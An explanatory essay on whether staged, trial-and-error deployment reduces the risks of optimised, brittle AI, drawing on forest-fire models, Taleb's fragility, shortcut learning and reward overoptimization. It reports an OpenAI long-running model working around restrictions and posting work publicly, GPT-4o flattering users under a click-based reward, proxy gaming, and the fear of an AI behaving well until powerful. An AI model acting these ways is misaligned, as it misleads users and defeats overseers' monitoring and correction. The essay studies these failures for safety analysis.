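# Whether gradual trial-and-error deployment reduces the risks of optimised, brittle AI systems

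## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Gradual deployment means releasing an AI system in limited steps, watching how it behaves at each step and correcting it before the next. Its defenders regard it as a safety measure because, they argue, developers tune AI systems closely to the conditions they expect, such systems fail when conditions change, and tests before release cannot find every such failure. They argue that a developer who starts small finds the remaining failures while they do little harm. Opponents answer that some failures never show up in a small trial and that others are too harmful to allow even once.

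OpenAI went through one such cycle in 2026. It had built a model to work alone on hard problems for very long periods, and the model had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. When the company allowed limited, monitored internal use, the model worked around restrictions, which no existing test had shown it doing. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can halt it. The company then restored limited access.

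This account comes from OpenAI itself, which tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. One effect was harmless but could not be undone. The model had posted some of its work on a public website, and by the time OpenAI closed the posting, several outsiders had seen it and used the method themselves.

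### The four premises

In general form, the argument runs like this:

1. Optimised systems are brittle.
2. Tests before release miss some of their failures.
3. Small releases reveal the missed failures at a tolerable cost.
4. Correcting those failures leaves the system more robust than it was.

If all four premises hold, gradual release lowers the risk. They make a good case for choosing it over releasing a system to everyone at once, but a weaker case for choosing it over testing for another six months or not releasing the system at all.

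An optimised system is one whose developers adjusted its design or parameters to score as well as possible on a stated measure under expected conditions. Chatbots are optimised during reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and developers update the model to make highly rated answers more likely. A reward signal is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Clicks measure whether an answer pleased someone, so they can reward flattery. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment that several changes combined to cause the fault, probably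 including the new signal.

A system is brittle if it works well under expected conditions and fails sharply under others. The failure usually follows a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system meets in use and those its developers trained or tested it on. In December 2025, for example, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where the company Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request for confirmation before it proceeds. This had worked in smaller outages. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that this time a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion on already jammed streets. The company paused its service on the Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon, Fortune (2025) reported.

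A robust system, by contrast, keeps acceptable performance when conditions change. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards institute's guidance on AI risk, adds that in unexpected settings the system should at least keep potential harm to people low. Anyone who calls a system robust has to say under what conditions. Waymo's driving software was robust to a single dark signal, since its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. But the fleet, with its confirmation step, was brittle when signals failed across the city at the same time.

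The brittleness premise would be false if higher scores under expected conditions came with equal or better performance under changed ones. This is possible in principle, because a developer can widen the range of conditions and optimise for the wider range. NIST claims only that accuracy and robustness can be in tension. The rest of the argument could hold without this premise, because systems also fail in use through ordinary programming mistakes, which a small release helps to find.

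Up-front testing is evaluation that a developer completes before releasing a system. For the GPT-4o update, it included standard sets of test questions, safety checks and long conversations between in-house experts and the model. No formal test tracked sycophancy, although some of the experts had said that the model felt slightly off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that pre-release results do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the world.

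*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines K_relevant as the set of behaviours and capabilities that matter in the contexts under assessment, and K_assessed as the set that evaluation has adequately characterised. Tests can miss a failure whenever K_relevant has members outside K_assessed. The testing premise is therefore false only if K_assessed covers all of K_relevant, as it might for a simple device whose every input an engineer can try. The premise is almost certainly true for a chatbot that accepts any text.

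That claim is weak, but people often move from it to the stronger claim that better testing would also have missed the failure. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, describes a tool from the health-software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in validation but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which nobody can know at the time a prediction would help. The essay describes such errors as hard to catch in complex models, but this one lay in the data, and a reviewer could in principle have found it before any hospital relied on the tool.

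Staged release means giving access to a system in steps, each larger than the last. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the time between steps is meant for watching for malicious use and studying possible harms. The paper also describes how the company Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022. The company first offered the model as a hosted service and planned to publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

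A crash in Las Vegas in April 2025 is a best-case example of the small-release premise. An empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, Amazon's driverless-car company, predicted that a slowly approaching car would keep going. The car stopped and the two collided, but nobody was hurt. According to Carrier Management (2025), Zoox paused operations for several days, wrote a software update and recalled 270 vehicles to apply it. Service then resumed, according to Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall for 270 robotaxis following Las Vegas collision*.

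Trial and error works less well for other faults. Some don't show up in what the developer measures. OpenAI had tried the GPT-4o update on a small number of users, and they liked it. Some faults appear only at scale. Waymo had set up its confirmation step during its early deployment, when a backlog of that size could not form. A system might also behave well only while its reach is small. Finally, the harm may be intolerable, above all where one failure could mean ruin, a loss after which no further trial is possible. The speed of the next step also matters. OpenAI took its update from that small trial to full release between a Thursday and a Friday, on a service that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

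The bluntest form of correction is rollback, in which a developer withdraws a released version and restores an earlier one. OpenAI began rolling back GPT-4o on the following Monday and needed about 24 hours to finish. Rollback also brings back the earlier version's faults, and it affects only what the developer still controls. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that restoring a configuration leaves any irreversible external effects in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that developers cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download.

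The correction premise holds only if repairs reach beyond the particular faults that users happened to expose, and remove old faults faster than they introduce new ones. Restoring the earlier system is not enough. Every correction is also a new release, so it can introduce faults of its own. The GPT-4o update gives some reason to worry about this, because it combined several intended improvements that had each looked beneficial alone.

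### Three meanings of "gradual"

Gradual deployment can mean that a developer increases, step by step, the number of users, the system's permissions, or the capability of the models it releases.

The most familiar form of gradual deployment adds users in stages. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a developer that runs the model on its own computers and opens it first to a small, selected group of businesses, then to more users. Because the developer controls every copy, it can update or shut down all of them with little disruption. Each stage brings more people and more varied requests, which create more chances for a rare fault to appear.

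Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, argue from the practice of the oil company ExxonMobil that permission is separate from capability. An employee may be able to do a task alone and still have to ask first. They apply this idea to AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal, and define five levels of permitted autonomy. At the lowest level, an agent carries out a bounded task when a person calls on it. At the second, it only advises. At the third, it acts under supervision, and its actions must be approved, reversible or otherwise limited in the harm they can do. At the fourth, people set goals and constraints but no longer approve single steps, and at the highest they set only policies. A company can move an agent up or down this scale without changing the underlying model. Zheng and colleagues demonstrated the scheme on one data-engineering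 agent, which shows that a company can use it, but how much harm it prevents remains open.

The models themselves can also grow in steps. In February 2019 OpenAI released a version of its language model GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and in August one with 774 million. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that findings from smaller models would inform decisions about larger ones. Iterative deployment extends this policy across successive generations of models. A developer releases one system after another, learning from the use of each and applying the lessons to the next. OpenAI's GPT series is the standard example.

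Evidence from one kind of step may be of little use for another. Suppose a million people have asked a model questions without serious trouble, and the developer now lets it make payments. The conversations tested its advice, which a person could ignore, but they provide almost no evidence of how often it would pay the wrong account. Evidence about a safeguard can have the same gap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that developers may never have tested the safeguard with the permissions in force after release.

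A successful trial with wide permissions and few users, by contrast, can miss problems that arise when more people use the system in more ways. Employees who use an agent at work are unlikely to attack it and seldom bring it their private troubles. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it had not focused primarily on people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, although this had become common.

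Lessons from earlier models can stop applying without warning. OpenAI's earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, but its long-running model often made further attempts. A developer who had watched the older models for a year would have had good evidence that the restrictions sufficed, but that evidence would have been out of date the day the new model arrived. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

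Real releases mix these kinds of step. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* describes a trial stage in which a developer can limit the share of requests that go to the new version, which users get it, which tools and data it may use, how many times it may use those tools, its running time and its budget. Calling a release gradual explains little unless we know which of these limits were lifted, and when. OpenAI's internal trial in 2026 was gradual mainly in its number of users. But it involved a new kind of model, which could act for hours without anyone supervising each step.

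### The rival positions

People disagree about whether the early steps of a gradual deployment reveal the failures that matter most, and about how much a developer can undo afterwards. They can all accept that tests miss some failures.

Advocates of thorough testing before deployment want a system kept from users until it meets criteria fixed in advance, with stricter criteria where more is at stake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports part of this position by calling for release criteria matched to an agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its field and the scope of its capabilities. It also calls for criteria for updating and retracting a system, so it does not advocate relying on testing alone.

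"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the fullest case for releasing AI gradually and correcting problems as they appear. It treats AI as a normal technology, like electricity, and calls for policy that builds resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected developments. The essay argues that a system that takes commands too literally would fail in minor uses long before anyone trusted it with consequential ones.

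OpenAI's stated position is to combine tests before release with limited, monitored use and the means to pause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise favours several layers of safeguards, because each has gaps. The combined approach leaves open how much testing a system needs before it reaches its first user.

The last position is that developers should not build systems they cannot correct. In business software this can be a modest rule. Zheng and colleagues, for example, would redesign any application whose risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level of autonomy. For AI far more capable than people, the rule is drastic. It rests on the fear that such a system could behave well in evaluation and early use, then turn harmful once it had enough power, so a clean record from gradual deployment would be no evidence that it was safe. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes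 this fear but rejects it, treating deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on before release and throughout deployment.

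## Does optimisation make a system fragile?

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle study the link between optimisation and brittleness with a simple model of a forest. A planner arranges the trees to get the largest possible harvest despite occasional fires. The harvest is large, but the forest is vulnerable to fires that start in unexpected places.

### Planting for the expected fires

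The forest is a square grid, 32 cells on each side in their examples. Each cell holds a tree or stands empty. One spark then lands somewhere on the grid. If it hits an empty cell, nothing burns. If it hits a tree, the fire spreads to the neighbouring trees, then to their neighbours, until it has burned the whole connected patch. The yield is the share of cells that still hold trees afterwards, averaged over all the places where the spark might land:

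yield = share of cells planted − average share burnt

If a planner scatters trees at random, adding more trees raises the yield only up to a point. At low density the trees form small separate patches, so a spark destroys little. Above a critical density, many of the trees join into one patch that spans the grid. A single spark can then burn a large part of the forest, and the yield falls towards zero as the planner adds more trees.

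A designed forest avoids this collapse. Carlson and Doyle started with an empty grid and added trees one at a time, always choosing the cell that gave the highest expected yield. This produced compact patches of trees separated by lines of empty cells, which act as firebreaks. Yields rose above 0.9, at densities where a random forest would lose most of its trees.

The planner has to know where sparks tend to fall to place the firebreaks well. Carlson and Doyle specified the exact pattern, in which sparks were common near one corner of the grid and extremely rare far from it. The optimised forest had many small patches of trees where sparks were common and a few large ones where they were rare. This makes sense because every firebreak takes up space that could hold trees.

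If sparks begin to fall evenly over the whole grid, a patch's chance of catching fire depends only on its area, so the large patches that the planner left undivided burn most often. The change doesn't affect a random forest, because nobody arranged it around a spark pattern. The optimised forest is also sensitive to mistakes in construction, since one tree in a firebreak is enough to let a fire through to the next patch.

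Carlson and Doyle use the term "highly optimised tolerance" to describe systems that tolerate the hazards their designers planned for but are unusually sensitive to other hazards and to design flaws. They see this in computer networks, which can lose a router without much trouble but are extremely sensitive to software bugs.

### A worked example

*Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, by Manning, Carlson and Doyle, describes a simpler version of the problem that leaves out the geometry. A designer divides a fixed amount of protection among several kinds of hazard. The more protection there is against a hazard, the smaller the loss when it strikes.

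Take two hazards, one with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.01. The designer has one unit of protection, and a hazard that receives the amount r causes a loss of 1/r. The task is to choose r₁ and r₂, which add up to 1, so as to minimise the expected loss:

0.99/r₁ + 0.01/r₂

At the best split, moving a little protection from one hazard to the other makes no difference to the expected loss. This happens when 0.99/r₁² equals 0.01/r₂², so each hazard should receive protection in proportion to the square root of its probability. The common hazard gets about 0.91 and the rare one about 0.09. The expected loss is 1.2, compared with 2.0 for an equal split.

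If the two hazards become equally likely, the optimised design loses about 6.0 on average, because it loses about 11 each time the formerly rare hazard occurs. The equal split still loses 2.0.

This result requires a large forecasting error. The optimised design outperforms the equal split unless the true probability of the rare hazard exceeds about 9 per cent, nine times the designer's estimate.

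A designer can also hedge against the hazards turning out to be equally likely. If she gives this a one in ten chance, the rare hazard's probability, averaged over both possibilities, rises to 0.059, and the best split is about 0.80 to 0.20.

| Design | Protection (common, rare) | Expected loss as forecast | Expected loss if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for the forecast | 0.91, 0.09 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
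| Hedged | 0.80, 0.20 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Equal split | 0.50, 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The hedge costs less than 0.1 in the expected case and roughly halves the loss in the other.

The example assumes a fixed amount of protection, so more protection against one hazard means less against the other. With three units of protection instead of one, the optimised design would lose only 2.0 after the change, the same as the equal split with one unit. An optimised system with far more resources can therefore match a cautious one even in conditions it was not designed for.

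### Optimising for fewer disasters

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, apply a related kind of caution to the forest. They point out that a planner who maximises the average yield will suffer disastrous fires from time to time even if the sparks fall exactly as forecast, since the large patches do occasionally catch fire. Their own planner dislikes large fires more than in proportion to their size. If s is the share of the forest that burns, the planner values the outcome as

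u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α

When α is 1, this planner maximises yield. At lower values, it penalises large fires more heavily. At α = −1, for example, a fire that burns 90 per cent of the forest counts 81 times as heavily as one that burns 10 per cent, although it is only nine times as large.

This caution reduced the yield only slightly. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the mean yield fell from 0.904 in the yield-maximising forest to 0.900 at α = −3 and 0.888 at α = −5, a reduction of less than 2 per cent. Yet large fires became much rarer, and the risk of losing the entire forest disappeared. Newman and colleagues add that the loss of yield could be greater in other models.

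Both planners optimise using the same information about sparks, so the difference in how often disasters happen comes from their goals. Brittleness thus results from optimising for the average under one forecast, and a designer can reduce it by optimising for something else.

The cautious forest might also cope better with a changed spark pattern, but this is less certain. Newman and colleagues conjecture that it would, because its largest patches are smaller, so a fire that starts in an unexpected place or spreads through a faulty firebreak has less to burn. This is plausible, but they did not simulate it. Carlson and Doyle recommend something similar, the common engineering practice of accepting less than peak yield to gain a margin against flaws.

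A developer who trains an AI model to make the fewest errors on average is much like the planner who maximises yield. The developer could penalise large errors more heavily, but this helps only with errors that occur in the training examples or that somebody thought to include. The planners had an easier task because they knew the true spark pattern in advance.

It is also uncertain how well the forest model describes real systems. Carlson and Doyle say that it does not realistically represent any specific system. It appeals partly because it predicts a power law for fire sizes, in which very large fires are rare but far more common than a bell curve would suggest, but the prediction depends on the version of the model. In the continuous version that Newman and colleagues solved, the share of fires above a given size falls as that size to the power −3/2, whereas measurements of real forest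 fires give a power of about −1/2. Manning and colleagues show that a version with separate categories of hazard gives −1/2 for a two-dimensional area.

Even a good match would be modest evidence. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (Marković and Gros, 2013) reviews several other mechanisms that produce similar patterns, and warns that limited data are often not enough to distinguish a power law from other heavy-tailed curves. The forest model shows how optimisation can make a system brittle, but measurements are needed to tell whether it has done so in a particular AI system.

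### Fragility as a response to shocks

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former trader, defines fragility by how harm grows with the size of a shock. A coffee cup survives thousands of small knocks but breaks in one fall from a table. Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, write this as an inequality. Let Π(z) be the effect of a shock of size z, with harm counted as a negative number. For any n greater than 1, up to the point where the object breaks,

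Π(nz) < n Π(z)

One large shock does more damage than n shocks combined that are each 1/n as large. Mathematicians call such a response concave. On a graph it curves downwards, so each equal increase in the shock does more damage than the previous one.

Taleb and Douady argue that for anything that has survived for long, harm must grow faster than the size of the shock. Small shocks vastly outnumber large ones. The earth has close to 8,000 earthquakes below magnitude 2 every day, for example. If damage were proportional to size, the small shocks would already have destroyed anything exposed to them for long. This argument works well for cups and houses, but it applies less to a new AI product, which has not yet survived many shocks.

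Variation harms a concave system because of Jensen's inequality: for a concave function f, the average of f(x) is never greater than f of the average x. Suppose a shock of size x does harm equal to x². Two shocks of size 5 do harm of 25 each, or 50 in total. One shock of size 10 followed by a quiet period does harm of 100. The average shock is 5 in both cases, but the uneven pair does twice the harm. If a shock instead brought a gain of x², the response would be convex, and the uneven pair would bring twice the benefit.

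Real responses often bend one way for small shocks and the other way for large ones. Taleb and Douady therefore base their formal definition on the worst outcomes. They choose a central value Ω and a much worse level K. The quantity s⁻ is the average shortfall below Ω, with outcomes above Ω counted as zero. The quantity ξ is the part of this shortfall that comes from outcomes below K. Fragility is the rate at which ξ grows as s⁻ grows:

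V = ∂ξ/∂s⁻

This relationship can be steep. If outcomes follow a bell curve and K lies three standard deviations below the centre, increasing the spread by 25 per cent makes ξ about six times as large. Taleb and Douady prove that an object is fragile in this sense if and only if its response to outside shocks is concave on the loss side. They add that structures built to withstand stress up to a certain level, and liable to collapse above it, are especially sensitive to errors about how stress is distributed.

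That last remark fits the optimised forest, but the two theories describe slightly different weaknesses. In the worked example, the expected loss rises linearly with the probability of the rare hazard. A designer who thinks that probability is equally likely to be 0 or 2 per cent therefore has the same expected loss as one who knows it is 1 per cent, and an estimate does damage only if it is too low on average. If the response to shocks is concave, however, variation in conditions does damage even when the designer has predicted the average correctly.

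When a system's response is concave, ten small failures do less harm than one failure ten times as large, which is a reason to start deployment small. But even many harmless failures do not show how large a shock would break the system.

Taleb connects fragility with optimisation more broadly than Carlson and Doyle do. A table on the website Edge gives his classification, which lists efficiency as fragile and redundancy as robust. The forest results suggest that his view is too sweeping, because the cautious planner kept about 98 per cent of the maximum yield.

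### When cheap trials pay

Taleb calls things that benefit from variation "antifragile". The formal definition requires a thing to gain from greater variation on the upside and have no fragility on the downside, so something that usually benefits from shocks but could be destroyed by one does not qualify.

Taleb (2012), in *Understanding is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)*, applies the idea to invention. He argues that the shape of the payoffs, rather than luck or planning, explains the gains from tinkering.

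A project that is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 10 has an average result of zero. If the firm can stop a failing project after losing 1, the average rises to (10 − 1)/2, or 4.5. If the project could instead gain 20 or lose 20, the average with the option to stop would be 9.5, because the possible gain doubles while the loss stays at 1. Without that option, the average would still be zero. If gains were capped at 1 and losses were not, the more variable project would be worse, with an average loss of 9.5 rather than 4.5.

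Trial and error works only under certain conditions. Taleb writes that it "cannot be unconditionally effective", since errors also bring down planes and buildings, and he argues for precaution rather than experiment where the loss could be ruinous. Moontower Meta's *taleb lessons*, a commentator's notes on his work, recommends keeping the cost of each trial low, running many trials and spreading small, equal bets. Five successive one-year options are better than a single five-year option, because each renewal is a chance to stop.

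A staged release of an AI system has a small downside and a large upside if the developer can stop the system before it does much damage, and if the trial reveals a fault that would have done far more damage at full scale. Capping the number of users doesn't guarantee a small downside, because the developer may still be unable to undo what the system has done outside the trial. This happened when outsiders copied the method that OpenAI's long-running model had posted on a public website.

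A group can also benefit from failures that kill some of its members. Taleb and Douady give natural selection as an example of something particularly antifragile. A more variable environment removes species that depended on one set of conditions and leaves the sturdier ones. The same can happen within a species. Suppose 10 of 1,000 bacteria can resist an antibiotic. The drug kills the other 990, the survivors multiply, and soon the population is as large as before and resistant.

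This works only if the members differ, some of them survive, and the survivors pass on whatever saved them. A fleet of robotaxis running the same software does not meet the first condition. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars shared the confirmation step that caused the backlog, so having more cars did not make their responses more varied. Instead, the developer of such a fleet can collect reports of a failure and send a repair to every car. This can be much faster than natural selection, but somebody has to notice the fault and understand it. It also differs morally from natural selection, because the repair may do nothing for the people whom the earlier version harmed, and they may never have agreed to take part in a trial.

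### A proposal for antifragile AI

Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, want to make antifragility a goal of AI safety. They object that researchers usually try to establish robustness once, before release, with a fixed set of tests, even though attackers, users and surroundings change afterwards. They call for controlled exposure to rare events, constant monitoring for new attacks and safe stress tests throughout a system's use.

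They would run most stress tests in simulations or isolated test environments, so that developers do not cause failures recklessly. When a test requires real use, they recommend giving an update to a small group of users first, or confining it to low-stakes uses. Their proposal therefore includes gradual deployment, but they ask more of it than most advocates do. They want each surprise to widen the range of conditions the system can handle, including conditions nobody has met yet.

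Jin and Lee compare the plan that is best for the world as it really is with the plan that looks best according to the developers' current picture of the world. The robustness gap is how much worse the second plan does in reality. It can be very large if the developers' picture leaves out a rare catastrophe. Jin and Lee call a system antifragile if its average gap, taken over all updates so far, falls as the updates continue, and fragile if that average rises.

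This definition is too generous. If the gap after each of four updates is 10, 6, 4 and 3, the running average falls from 10 to 5.75, so the system counts as antifragile. But the developers could have achieved this by fixing known faults, without any shock. If a fifth update then widens the gap to 5, the running average still falls, to 5.6, so the system still counts as antifragile even though it has become less safe. The gap is also hard to measure, because it depends on the best plan for the real world, which nobody knows. Jin and Lee suggest estimating it with detailed simulations and limited data from stress tests.

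An earlier definition by one of the two authors stays closer to Taleb. Jin (2024), in *Preparing for Black Swans*, starts from online learning, the study of algorithms that make a decision in each round, observe the cost and adjust. Dynamic regret is the difference between the algorithm's total cost and that of a rival who makes the ideal decision every time:

R = Σ ℓₜ(aₜ) − Σ ℓₜ(uₜ)

Here ℓₜ is the cost function in round t, aₜ is the algorithm's decision and uₜ is the rival's. Jin calls an algorithm antifragile if its regret is a strictly concave function of how much the environment varies. For example, if regret grew with the square root of variation, four times as much variation would only double it. This shape matches Taleb's, because a concave cost is a convex payoff. But regret still grows with variation in this example. It is useful that regret grows less than proportionally, but this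 does not mean the algorithm benefits from disorder.

Even this weaker property may be impossible to achieve. Jin cites a proof that, against a hostile environment, regret must grow at least as fast as √(T(1 + V)), where T is the number of rounds and V is the total movement of the ideal decision. If the ideal decision keeps moving at a steady pace, V grows in proportion to T, and so does the minimum regret. The average regret per round then never approaches zero, however long the algorithm learns.

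Jin replies that real environments are rarely so hostile. They often change smoothly, or have hidden states that an algorithm could learn to recognise before a shift occurs. He concedes that assuming smooth and predictable change may rule out the surprises the theory is meant to handle. Trial and error generally has the same problem, because past failures help a developer prepare for future ones only to the extent that the two are similar.

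Jin and Lee make the stronger claim that catastrophic surprises are inevitable in sufficiently complex AI systems. They rely on a theorem that in any environment with at least three states and two steps, it is possible to construct mistaken beliefs under which the plan that looks best is disastrous in reality. But the theorem shows only that such beliefs can exist, not that the developers of a given system hold them. Their examples, such as the repeated discovery of new ways around chatbots' safeguards, are better evidence on that point.

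It is also unclear how much the proposal adds to existing methods. In robust optimisation, for example, the designer lists the disturbances that might occur and then minimises the loss in the worst of them. In the worked example, the designer would choose the equal split, with a worst-case loss of 2. A third hazard missing from the list would receive no protection, and its loss would have no limit. Jin and Lee would add the new hazard to the list once it appeared, which is good advice but comes too late for the first people affected. If the designer then divided the same protection equally among the three hazards, the worst-case loss would be 3, so the system would be slightly weaker against the first two. It would grow stronger overall only if the designer found more protection.

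Antifragility differs less from online learning. Jin and Lee say that most online algorithms only limit the loss from a surprise, whereas an antifragile system would use the surprise to widen the range of conditions it can handle safely. But they take their measure of success from online learning, so an algorithm that lowers its regret already meets it. They acknowledge that designing methods that reliably shrink the gap is still an open problem.

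Jin and Lee's most distinctive claim is that new vulnerabilities would appear less and less often in an antifragile system, because each failure would also protect against related ones. Developers already train models on the attacks that defeat them and hire people to search for weaknesses, but Jin and Lee argue that this work tends to fix one fault at a time. A system that did better would be an advance, and researchers could test for it by counting the new kinds of failure they find with a constant amount of searching.

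So far the case rests mainly on analogy. Jin and Lee mention vaccination, muscles that grow with exercise, bacteria that become resistant, controlled burning of forests and entrepreneurs who learn from failure. In several of these examples, an existing mechanism turns damage into strength. The immune system keeps a memory of an infection, and muscle tissue rebuilds itself. An AI model with fixed parameters has no comparable mechanism, so a failure leaves it unchanged until someone retrains it. The examples are also all successes, but infections can cause lasting injury, and many failed entrepreneurs do not try again.

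Jin and Lee also cite work on AI itself, including test sets that improve models through repeated rounds of questions that people write to make the models fail. They describe these as partial examples and report no experiments of their own. In a direct test, researchers would expose one copy of a model to a series of small failures and corrections, and give another copy an equal amount of ordinary training. They would then compare the two on kinds of failure new to both.

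## Do AI systems break when conditions change?

The planner in the forest model knew how likely a spark was in every cell, but the developer of an AI model has only examples. Training can produce any rule that fits those examples, and the rule may be wrong in a way that makes no difference until conditions change. Researchers described the main forms of this problem between 2020 and 2022, in systems much weaker than today's.

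### Learning the wrong cue

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared in other places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to tell them apart by position rather than shape.

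Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut, meaning that it works on data like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. At least three rules would have solved the original task: judging by shape, judging by location, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Developers usually test a model on examples picked at random from the same collection as the training data. All three rules would pass that test, but a test with moved or resized shapes would tell them apart.

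A classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays did well on scans from the hospitals that had supplied its training data and surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and it used how common pneumonia was at that hospital to help make its predictions.

Geirhos and colleagues argued that larger datasets would not remove shortcuts, because cows mostly stand on grass in large photo collections too. But a designer can sometimes rule out a shortcut. For example, a convolutional network could not have used location to separate the stars from the moons, because it applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image.

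### Equal scores, different models

Some shortcuts are the best rule for the training data, so any well-trained model will use them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines cases where the data leave the choice of rule open. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on test data from the same conditions as the training data. Which of these models the developer gets then depends on an arbitrary setting, such as the random seed, a number that controls chance elements of training like the order of the examples.

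A developer can detect the problem by training several copies that differ only in the random seed and running stress tests on behaviour the ordinary test does not cover. If all the copies get worse by the same amount, the training data probably do not match the new conditions. If some copies perform well and others fail, the procedure is underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues found signs of this in every application they examined, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

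The problem persists in newer models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model six times on 460 hours of recordings, using a different seed each time. The six copies' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on new recordings of the same kind, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection of speech. A developer who picked the copy with the best score on the first test would have picked the worst one for the other collection, though six copies are too few to show that this is typical.

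More varied data helped. Ginjala and colleagues also measured how unequally the model treated different groups of speakers. With 460 hours of clean recordings, changing the seed shifted 23 of these 30 measures more than changing the audio compression did. With 960 hours, including more varied recordings, the seed had the larger effect on only six. More data alone may not be enough, because going from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech made the copies differ more.

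Their study also comes close to directly testing whether optimisation causes brittleness. When they optimised further by training on the same recordings three times instead of once, accuracy on familiar speech did not change, but the copies differed more in how they treated groups of speakers, so results beyond familiar speech were less predictable. This finding is based on four seeds per setting in one family of models.

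Underspecification makes it harder to learn from a small release. If the developer retrains the model after a trial, the new version may have the same test score but behave differently in use, so some of the trial's evidence would no longer apply. An average score can hide the difference. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with two copies of a language model that are both 60 per cent accurate but make the same prediction only 20 per cent of the time.

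The remedy may require a smaller sacrifice than the forest's firebreaks did. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that a developer can steer training towards a sounder rule without losing accuracy under the original conditions, since some of the models that perform equally well under those conditions may already use such a rule.

### Pushing a proxy too far

Optimisation can also cause the change in conditions. A reward model is trained on examples of a language model's answers to predict how people would rate them. As developers train the language model to get higher predicted ratings, its answers become less like those examples, and the predictions become less reliable.

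Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's preferences, then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked its answers with the gold model. One of their optimisation methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model generates n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score.

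The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's original ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks as d grows. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5. It returns to its starting value at d = 5, and beyond that the answers are worse than before optimisation. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the second d in the formula.

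Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. Each point gained on the proxy then adds half a point to the true score on average, so the true score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. A fall requires a worse error, such as the proxy consistently overrating a certain kind of answer.

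Larger proxy models and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy more than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its original answers. A penalty for moving away from the original answers had much the same effect as stopping earlier.

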